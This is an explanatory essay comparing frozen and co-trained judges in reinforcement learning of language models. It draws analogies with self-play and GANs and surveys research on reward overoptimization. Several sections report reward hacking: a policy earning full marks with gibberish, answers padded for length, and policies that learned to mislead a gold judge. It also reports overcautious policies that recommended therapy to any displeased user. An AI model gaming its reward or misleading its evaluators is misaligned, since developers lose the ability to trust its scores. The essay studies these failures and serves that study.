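# Training a policy and its judge together: the analogy with generative adversarial networks

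## Policies, judges and the idea of training them together

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models, the score is often hard to get. A program can check a calculation against the known result or run code against tests, but no program of that kind can tell whether an essay is good. For tasks like essay writing, developers often use a second model to give the score. The second model makes mistakes, and training tends to push the first model towards answers that the second model scores too highly.

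One proposed remedy is to keep retraining the judge while the policy trains against it, so that the judge's standard rises as the policy's work improves. This resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which two neural networks train against each other. It also resembles self-play, which Go programs used to reach superhuman strength. It isn't obvious that either comparison holds, though both are attractive.

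### How a policy learns from scores

The model being trained is usually called the *policy*. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each answer is given a number called the *reward*. The goal of training is to raise the average reward of the policy's answers.

A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of the tides for a ten-year-old, and the policy writes four answers with rewards of 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the result is the answer's *advantage*:

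| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.85 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| B | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The update then makes A a good deal more likely and B slightly more likely, and it pushes C and D down by the same amounts. For each answer, the quantity that the algorithm tries to increase is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

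where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clipping limits how much one update can gain from a single answer. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, once the probability of a good answer has risen by a fifth, raising it further brings no more benefit in that step.

The advantages depend only on how rewards compare within the group. If every reward in the table were ten points higher, the advantages would be the same, and if all four answers earned equal rewards, the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. GRPO reinforces rare successes very strongly. In a group of sixteen where one answer earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful answer has an advantage of about 3.9, whether it contains a real insight or benefits from a flaw in the scoring.

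The last term in the formula is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a fixed earlier model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, the measure of distance between the two). GRPO estimates it as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the earlier model's probability for a piece of text divided by the current policy's. This is zero when the two agree, about 0.19 when the policy has doubled the probability and about 0.31 when it has halved it. *DeepSeekMath* explains that the penalty guards against training too hard on a learned scorer's scores.

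The weight $\beta$ determines how closely the penalty holds the policy to the earlier model. In *DeepSeekMath* it was 0.04. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a weight of only 0.001, and replaced the earlier model with the current policy every 400 steps (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). Some recent work drops the penalty altogether. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so when training models to use tools on mathematical problems, with fixed rules supplying the reward. Dropping the penalty seems natural there, since fixed rules leave the policy less to exploit.

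### Verifiers and judges

The GRPO update does not depend on where the rewards come from. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts rewards into those based on rules, those based on models and those that a model gives itself. For co-training, the most important distinction is between a verifier and a judge.

A *verifier* is a check that does not depend on learned judgment. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with verifiers alone. For mathematics, the policy had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. Over 10,400 training steps, with 16 sampled answers per question, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Verifiers can also be wrong,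 for instance when the tests miss a bug, but the error stays in the same part of the check, where a programmer can find and fix it.

A *judge* is a learned model that scores answers. The literature also calls it a reward model, a grader or a critic. Developers commonly train one on pairs: for each prompt there are two answers, and a label that marks one of them as better. People find it easier to pick the better of two essays than to grade each on a scale with any consistency. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers the standard way of turning such choices into a score. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If the judge gives scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ to two answers, the model takes the probability that a labeller prefers A to be

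$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\sigma(s_A-s_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the judge under which the labels actually collected are most probable. That amounts to minimizing, over all pairs, the loss

$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}}-s_{\text{rejected}}).$$

If the judge scores the preferred answer one point above the other, it gives the label a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the preferred answer one point below, the probability is 0.27, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the gap between the scores is nearly three times as strong. A judge therefore learns mainly from the pairs that it gets wrong or can barely separate.

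The loss contains only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't matter for GRPO, which subtracts the group average anyway, and *DeepSeekMath* mentions that GRPO fits well with judges trained on pairs. A bigger problem is that the loss fixes the judge's scores only on the kinds of answers that appear in the pairs. On other text, the score is whatever the network happens to produce. The policy changes during training, so its later answers can look quite different from the ones the judge was trained on.

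For the final DeepSeek-R1 model, which also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, DeepSeek trained a judge on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, labelled the pairs by rating each one four times with the two answers in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap between the ratings, and they balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the judge would not simply learn to like long ones. For reasoning tasks, they refused to use a judge. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons. Learned judges had proved open to *reward hacking* in large training runs, meaning that the policy gained reward without gaining the quality the reward was meant to measure. Retraining the judge to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

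That second reason concerns the difference between a *frozen judge*, which stays fixed while the policy trains, and *co-training*, in which developers repeatedly update the judge during that training. The researchers behind *DeepSeekMath* already used a version of co-training, reasoning that an old judge may no longer be good enough to supervise the current policy. After each round, they built new training data for the judge from the policy's latest answers, mixed in 10% older data, trained the judge further and then resumed training the policy against it.

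### Self-play and GANs

The hope behind co-training owes a lot to the success of self-play in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with random moves and learned only from games against itself. A single network proposed moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search through possible continuations improved on those proposals. The rules of Go determined the winner of each game. The network then trained to imitate the moves that the search had preferred and to predict the winner. Because the opponent was a copy of the program, it grew stronger as the player did and remained hard to beat. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The copy that generated AlphaGo Zero's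 training games was replaced only when a newer one won more than 55% of the games between them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program's successor, AlphaZero, which dropped that test, updated one network continually and learned chess and shogi as well.

AlphaGo Zero's learned estimate of the chance of winning was close to a judge. It guided the search and changed throughout training along with the choice of moves. Silver and colleagues report that learning still went smoothly, without the oscillations that earlier work had led people to expect. But training compared that estimate with the actual result of every finished game. The task stayed hard because the opponent kept improving, and the rules of the game ensured that the score was correct. A co-trained judge for essays would have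 to keep the task hard and the scores accurate without a game result to correct it.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which consists of two networks. The generator produces imitations of data such as photographs, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. The generator is trained to make the discriminator err, so each network's task gets harder as the other improves. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police, who ideally compete until nobody can tell the forged notes from the real ones.

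### The exchange between Patel and Karpathy

In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy whether language models need something similar. Karpathy is an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI in its early days and led the self-driving programme at Tesla. Patel published the interview as *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

Karpathy had just explained why he distrusts language models as judges. They have billions of parameters, and a policy trained against one will almost certainly find *adversarial examples*, inputs to which the judge gives a badly wrong score. He thought such training might work for 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. He recalled a run on mathematics problems in which the reward suddenly rose to a perfect score. The solutions began reasonably and then broke down into "dhdhdhdh". This string was not in the judge's training data, and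 the judge gave it full marks. If such an answer replaced answer D in the table above, with a reward of 1.0, GRPO would give it an advantage of 1.3, the highest in the group, and the advantage of the best real explanation would fall from 1.4 to 0.6.

Patel asked whether better judges would then require "some sort of GAN-like approach", with training to make them more robust. Karpathy replied that the labs were probably doing this already. A lab can take the "dhdhdhdh" answer, add it to the judge's training data with a score of zero, and train again. But the new judge has its own adversarial examples, and there are infinitely many of them. Karpathy said they would probably become harder to find after a few rounds, though he was not certain of that for a model with perhaps a trillion parameters. He suspected the field still needs other ideas.

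The two halves of that reply support opposite conclusions, and much depends on which matters more in practice. An infinite supply of bad inputs need not make training fail, because the policy samples at most a few dozen answers per prompt and learns only from those. If each retraining of the judge moves the remaining flaws further from anything the policy is likely to write, the policy might improve for a long time before it finds one. But GRPO gives rare successes a large weight, so the policy has to find a flaw only a few times before training begins to reinforce the answers that exploit it.

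Karpathy's repair also assumes that somebody knows the answer deserves a zero. Anyone can see that with "dhdhdhdh", but with a fluent essay that rests on a false premise, the correct label may be as hard to get as a good judge.

*DeepSeek-R1* presents a very optimistic view of reinforcement learning for any task that a verifier can check, but a much less optimistic one for tasks such as writing, where it describes scaling pure reinforcement learning as an open challenge. DeepSeek's training schedule reflects this difference. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with verifiers alone. In the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, the researchers used the judge's preference scores only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The comparison is loose, since the two runs started from different models and had different aims.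 If a judge remains useful for only a few hundred steps, reinforcement learning will improve a model's essays and advice somewhat, but it won't keep improving them as it did play at Go. Continued improvement without a verifier requires a judge that remains useful for thousands of steps, and co-training is one of the more obvious ways to try to get one.

Whether joint training works depends on whether the policy and judge settle or keep reacting to each other's latest changes, and on whether training stays tied to the real quality of the answers. Either can happen without the other. The policy and judge could settle on a style of answer that is confident and well organized but wrong, and further updates would change neither of them. They could also keep changing for an entire run while the answers steadily improved.

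## What happens when the judge stays fixed, and what updating it changes

A frozen judge usually works well at first because the policy's early answers resemble those in the judge's training data. The scores are roughly right, so reward and quality rise together. As training goes on, the policy drifts to answers that the data did not cover, and training favours the ones the judge overrates.

A judge's accuracy on a random sample of answers can therefore be misleading. The judge might score 99 answers in 100 sensibly, and the policy could still end up writing mostly answers like the one the judge gets wrong. Researchers call the result *overoptimization*, where further training raises the reward but lowers the quality of the answers.

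In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a policy and its judge together on video games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better behaviour. The judge learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained against the judge. As the policy changed, the judge kept learning from new clips of it. In one experiment, which used the game's own score instead of people to compare clips, the researchers gave the judge only comparisons from the beginning of training, and the policies did badly. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and the same volley repeated endlessly. The researchers attributed the failures to the judge having captured only part of the true reward. This makes sense for Pong, because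 a beginner loses almost every point, so early clips probably show many lost points and very few won.

### The curve of true against judged reward

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true quality of the answers at every stage of training, and collecting enough human ratings for that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" judge, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. They trained no policy against the gold judge, so its scores could serve as the measure of true quality.

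The smaller judge's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance between the current policy and the starting one, and the starting policy scores zero. Roughly, $\alpha$ stands for the improvement that the judge can deliver and $\beta$ for the rate at which its errors eat into that. A little calculus puts the peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gold score of $\beta d^*$. At about 2.7 times that distance ($e$ times, to be exact) the gold score is back at zero, and the training has achieved nothing.

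Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and higher. Training the judges on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. A larger policy did not overoptimize faster. The KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner on the same curve, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that the KL result may depend on their settings.

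Part of the gap between the two scores is noise. If a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, then picking high scorers partly selects for positive errors, and the real gain is smaller than the judged one. Simple noise like this shrinks the gain but cannot make the gold score fall. The gold score falls only if the judge becomes systematically wrong as answers move away from its training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge learns to reward length, and it continues to do so after the extra words have stopped helping.

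The same curve appears with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a language model uses to grade each answer. In the medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one reason. In the rubrics it analyses, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something and only 8.6% for avoiding something. Over training, the policy's success rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the "include" items and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the "avoid" items. The answers also got longer and made more false claims. This is a correlation, but one would expect it if the policy were adding material to collect points.

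Could a developer simply collect more comparisons before training starts? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that this has sharply diminishing returns. In their model, the gain in true quality can be at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL distance the policy may travel, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea of the proof is simple. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The data carry no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million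 raises the ceiling from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. In experiments with judges of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely.

The proof assumes that whoever chooses the pairs has no information about which answers are good. Updating the judge during training breaks that assumption, because the new pairs come from a policy that has already improved. So the bound limits what a developer can gain from more data at the start of training, but not what the same effort could achieve later.

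### Refreshing the judge with new human comparisons

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried updating the judge in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first tested how far they could trust a fixed one. They split their human comparisons into two halves, trained a judge on each, then trained policies against one judge and checked them with the other. The two judges' scores agreed early in training, but later the second judge gave lower scores. Bai and colleagues attributed this gap to a shortage of high-scoring answers in the data.

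To address this, Bai and colleagues had paid crowdworkers chat with the best current policies and choose between two replies at each turn. They added these choices to the old data, trained a new judge on all of it, and trained a new policy against that judge. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected 22,000 new comparisons. For a controlled test, they trained two judges on about 44,000 comparisons each, then trained a policy against each judge with the same settings. The first judge's data came entirely from the original model. The second judge's data came in equal thirds from the original model, from answers that an earlier judge had picked as the best of several, and from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. Since the amounts of data were equal, the advantage must have come from which answers people had compared,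 or possibly from better labelling, because Bai and colleagues suspect that their crowdworkers improved over the project.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the gain from refreshing the judge. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new judge for each, the gold score ends $\beta d\log k$ higher than with a frozen judge. At the distance where the gold score peaks under a frozen judge, four stages would multiply the gain by about 2.4. If each stage went that far, $k$ stages would give $k$ times the gain, without limit, but they expect the result to stop holding beyond some number of stages. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so that each new judge is as good at comparing excellent answers as the first was at comparing mediocre ones. Anthropic's judges were less accurate on better answers. The final one agreed with people on 74% of pairs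 from the original model, 70% of pairs from the best-of-several answers and 67% of pairs from the refreshed policies.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran a small-scale version of the experiment suggested by the formula. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their judges had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge supplied new labels in each of four rounds. The gap between judged and gold scores narrowed from round to round. Most of the improvement had come by the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each judge on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked clearly better than training it on only the newest ones.

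Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to restart from the original model with the new judge after each round. Their least encouraging result came from continuing with the latest policy instead. It overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. They think this happened because the policy's output narrows during long training, which leaves little variety for a better judge to select from. Co-training by definition continues with the same policy, so if the result holds for larger models, the judge has to be corrected before the policy has gone far in exploiting the judge's errors.

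### Using a stronger judge instead

Freezing a much better judge might avoid these problems. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta tested one version of this idea in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They compared ordinary judges, which give a score immediately, with reasoning judges, which write out their reasoning first. A gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores, and also trained the reasoning judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. They then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against frozen judges for up to 1,200 steps.

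Every policy eventually got nearly the maximum reward from the judge it trained against. With ordinary judges, the gold judge's scores peaked and then fell badly. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising to the end of training.

| Frozen judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
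| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, ordinary | 87.8 | peaks, then falls |
| 14B, ordinary, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | peaks, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | peaks, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | keeps rising |

The agreement figures, where 100 means perfect agreement, come from a fixed set of test answers and did not reliably predict what happened in training. The judge with the highest agreement in the table led to reward hacking, even though the one with the lowest did not. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before scoring did worse than those that wrote 200, and those that wrote nearly 1,000 did best. Judges that write this much need a lot of computing power, and in this study they took as many processors as training the policy.

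When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies with high gold scores had learned to mislead the gold judge. The gold scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, presumably when the policies found the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, one of the 8-billion-parameter policies beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but it still worked.

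This result is a problem for frozen judges and for some ways of updating them. If the researchers had refreshed the training judge with new labels from the gold judge, the gold judge would have labeled the misleading answers as good. The result also casts some doubt on treating one model's scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold once policies could manipulate a judge, though they thought their own models were too weak to do so.

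### The same discriminator, frozen and co-trained

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of a fixed judge with an updated one. It introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a policy learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat by training against a discriminator that learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answers above the policy's.

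Both versions of the experiment began with one pass through the training data, about 800 steps, in which the policy learned to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers. For the frozen version, the researchers then kept the policy fixed while they trained the discriminator for two passes on the policy's answers and GPT-5-Chat's. They then froze the discriminator and trained the policy against it. For the co-trained version, the discriminator warmed up alongside the policy during the first pass, and the two then trained against each other for two more passes.

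With the frozen discriminator, reward hacking appeared after about 300 steps. The policy's answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged about 330 on the main test set. With the co-trained discriminator, Chi and colleagues report stable training over thousands of steps and no sign of reward hacking. "Thousands" slightly overstates the length, since the whole run took about 2,400 steps and only about 1,600 of them were adversarial. Even so, the adversarial part ran more than five times as long as training with the frozen discriminator did before reward hacking appeared.

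Length is the only symptom of hacking that the researchers describe, but a policy could exploit a discriminator in other ways. Co-training also did not entirely remove the drift towards longer answers. The largest GAD policy averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, up from 322 before training, even at a checkpoint that the researchers had chosen partly because its answers were of acceptable length.

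The frozen discriminator was trained for as many passes as the other discriminator was in the adversarial phase, so the problem wasn't too little training. But every weak answer in its data came from one version of the policy. It learned to separate GPT-5-Chat's answers from that version's answers, and it could use any feature that distinguished them. As soon as the policy began to change, the discriminator had to score a kind of text that its data didn't include.

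The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether this kind of discriminator needs updating, and it seems to. It's a weak test of frozen judges in general, because a developer who planned to freeze a judge would normally train it on answers from many models, with labels for which answer is better rather than which model wrote it. Liu and colleagues did use answers from a pool of models, and their ordinary judges failed as well, so the failure is probably not peculiar to GAD, though its speed may be. A useful control would be a discriminator trained on answers from many stages of a policy's development and then frozen. If it remained reliable for 1,600 steps, the variety of the data would explain most of GAD's result, and continual updating would matter less than it appears to.

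### Correcting errors and raising the standard

Updating the judge can correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit, as in Karpathy's proposal to add the nonsense answer to the training data with a score of zero. It can also teach the judge to tell good answers from better ones. These experiments mostly do not separate the two effects.

*Cooper* (2025) gives a fairly clean example of correction, on mathematics problems with known answers. With a frozen judge, accuracy on the test set MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the rewards jumped to nearly the maximum. With a judge updated during training, the rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. Updating the judge prevented a large loss, but on these figures it raised accuracy hardly at all above the frozen run's level before the collapse.

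A judge can stop being useful even if it has no exploitable errors. In the earlier example of explaining the tides to a ten-year-old, suppose the judge has learned only to check for the moon's gravity. Early in training, that separates good answers from bad ones. Later, every answer mentions it, and four answers might score 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, with meaningless differences between them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is now about 0.007, so the first answer gets an advantage of +1.4 and the last gets −1.4. Those are the same advantages that the best and worst answers got when the rewards ranged from 0.85 to 0.15. The policy is now training at full strength on noise, and fixing this requires a judge that can tell which correct explanations are clearer.

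*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the judge's accuracy among the best answers affects the outcome of training more than its overall accuracy does. Anthropic's experience with harmlessness training is consistent with this. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the model and pick the *more* harmful of two replies. The data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but little information about what makes an excellent reply to a sensitive question. The resulting policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. More examples of bad replies would not have fixed that. Bai and colleagues planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply instead.

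Some evidence also comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares frozen and co-trained critics, which here are models that write comments to help the policy revise its attempts. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the frozen critic looked strong early on, but its policy's progress then slowed, and the policy with the co-trained critic overtook it. The paper's explanation is that the policy's later mistakes were subtler, so comments suited to the early ones no longer helped. This is closer to raising the standard than to repairing an exploit, although nobody has isolated the cause.

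Updating the judge resembles self-play only if the standard rises, and repairing the judge's errors doesn't raise it. A higher standard requires labels that separate good answers from better ones, which are hard to get. Even on ordinary pairs, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A developer could let the judge and policy learn the finer distinctions from each other, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that without outside grounding, both can come to rely on the same shortcuts.

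## The adversarial game behind GANs, and whether its judge is an opponent

A GAN's discriminator trains on labels that record whether each text came from the developer's collection of reference answers or from the policy, so nobody has to rate answers or choose between them. If the references are good, this gets around the shortage of labels that separate good answers from better ones. But the discriminator's score estimates how likely a text is to be a reference answer, which can be quite different from how good the text is.

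### The game and its equilibrium

Goodfellow and colleagues define the game with a single quantity, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers. For a policy that answers prompts, let $p(y)$ be the probability that a reference answer to a given prompt is $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the policy writes $y$. The discriminator gives each answer a score $D(y)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference. The quantity is

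$$V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log D(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log(1-D(y))].$$

The first term is an average over reference answers and the second is an average over the policy's answers. Both are negative, and $V$ is close to zero when the discriminator is confident and right about nearly every text. Confident mistakes lower $V$ sharply, so the discriminator can't maximize $V$ by rejecting everything. Scoring every text at 0.01 would give a $V$ of −4.6, compared with about −1.4 for scoring every text at 0.5.

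For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is easy to work out. Each answer contributes $p(y)\log D(y)+q(y)\log(1-D(y))$ to $V$, and this is largest when

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks what causes the tides, and only three answers are possible. The reference answers come from a group of people, a fifth of whom blame the wind.

| Answer | Reference probability $p$ | Policy probability $q$ | Best discriminator's score $D^*$ |
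| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The moon | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| The moon and the sun | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| The wind | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 |

The formula gives the same result as counting. Out of 100 reference answers and 100 policy answers, about 50 of the references and 80 of the policy answers would be "the moon". An answer of "the moon" is therefore a reference with probability 50/130, or 0.38.

The policy's usual answer gets the lowest score, so training pushes the policy towards the other two. "The moon and the sun" is more complete than "the moon", but "the wind" is wrong, and it scores highly only because the policy gives it less often than it appears in the references. An answer's score therefore depends on how often the policy already gives it. If the policy came to say "the moon and the sun" 60% of the time, the score for that answer would fall from 0.75 to 0.33, although the answer would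 be just as good.

The pushing stops when the policy gives each answer exactly as often as the references do. Putting $D^*$ into $V$ gives

$$V=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p,q),$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL distance of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. In the example $V$ is −1.28, and the lowest value the policy can reach is −1.39. At that point every answer scores one half. The discriminator can't do better than guess, and the policy can't earn more by changing its answers, so this is the equilibrium. It isn't an improvement for anyone who wants to know about tides. The policy began with 90% right answers and ends with 80%, because it has learned to blame the wind as often as people do.

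The equilibrium discriminator is also useless as a judge. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows why in a proof for a family of GAN games with a finite set of possible answers. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its probability on the answers with the highest score. With the scores in the table, it would always answer "the moon and the sun". The generator can exploit any difference between scores this way, so a discriminator that has to commit first does best by scoring every answer equally. A policy trained on those equal scores with GRPO would learn only noise.

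Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches the equilibrium under generous assumptions: the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, the changes are small, and the updates act directly on the generator's probabilities. In practice, developers adjust the weights of two finite networks in turn, and Goodfellow and colleagues themselves gave each network one step at a time. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the ideal analysis does not hold for finite models and samples, and that real training can cycle.

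Developers also tend to change the generator's objective. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the generator's samples and scores them near zero, where $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggest that the generator maximize $\log D$ instead of minimizing $\log(1-D)$. At a score of 0.01, the same small shift in the discriminator's log-odds changes $\log D$ about a hundred times as much as it changes $\log(1-D)$. The equilibrium is the same, but the two networks' gains and losses no longer sum to zero. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the zero-sum version as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse.

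### From a generator to a policy

Pixels vary continuously and both models are neural networks, so training an image generator can use more than the discriminator's score. The training algorithm can also calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect that score, and adjust the generator's weights accordingly. This doesn't work for text, because words are discrete and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

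Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, solved this by treating the generator as a policy in reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the finished text is real. The reward arrives only at the end, which they compare to Go. To judge a token in the middle of a text, they had the policy complete the text several times from that point and averaged the discriminator's scores.

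*SeqGAN* first trains the policy to imitate real texts, and the discriminator to distinguish those texts from the policy's first attempts. It then alternates rounds of policy updates with rounds of training the discriminator on equal numbers of real and newly generated texts. This method produced better poems, speeches and music than imitation alone, including in the opinion of human experts. Someone using GRPO could keep nearly all of this procedure. The main change would be to compare several complete answers to the same prompt instead of completing partial texts many times.

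Agents need a further extension because their actions affect the situations they meet next. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started with a two-step method for learning from an expert's demonstrations. The first step finds a cost function under which the expert does better than any other policy, and the second trains a new policy to minimize that cost. Ho and Ermon proved that the two steps together amount to matching how often the expert encounters each situation and takes each action in it. The match is exact when the cost function is unrestricted.

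A discriminator then supplies the cost. It learns to tell the policy's pairs of situation and action from the expert's, while the policy learns to produce pairs that look like the expert's. Apart from an optional bonus for keeping the policy's behaviour varied, this training minimizes the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as a GAN.

Ho and Ermon also explain why a policy shouldn't exactly match a finite set of demonstrations. Most situations never appear in the data, so a policy that matched it exactly could never enter them. The problem is extreme for essays, because a prompt usually has only one reference answer out of an enormous number of possible texts. For that data, the ideal discriminator $D^*$ would give the stored reference a score of 1 and every different answer from the policy a score of 0, which would teach the policy only to reproduce the references. In practice, a discriminator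 is useful because it relies on features that references to many different prompts share instead of memorizing each reference, so it should never reach $D^*$.

Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, fit GANs into a standard design from reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic method, a policy (the actor) chooses actions, a second model (the critic) learns to predict the resulting reward, and the actor trains on the critic's predictions. Normally the two have compatible aims, since better predictions give the actor better guidance. Pfau and Vinyals describe a task in which this same design turns into a GAN:

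- The actor produces an image.
- The environment chooses at random whether to show the critic this image or a real one.
- The reward is 1 if the image is real and 0 if it is the actor's.
- The critic predicts the reward from the image, which is exactly the discriminator's job.

The actor has to be "blind", meaning it cannot see the real image, because otherwise it could copy that image. Its weights stay unchanged whenever the environment shows a real image.

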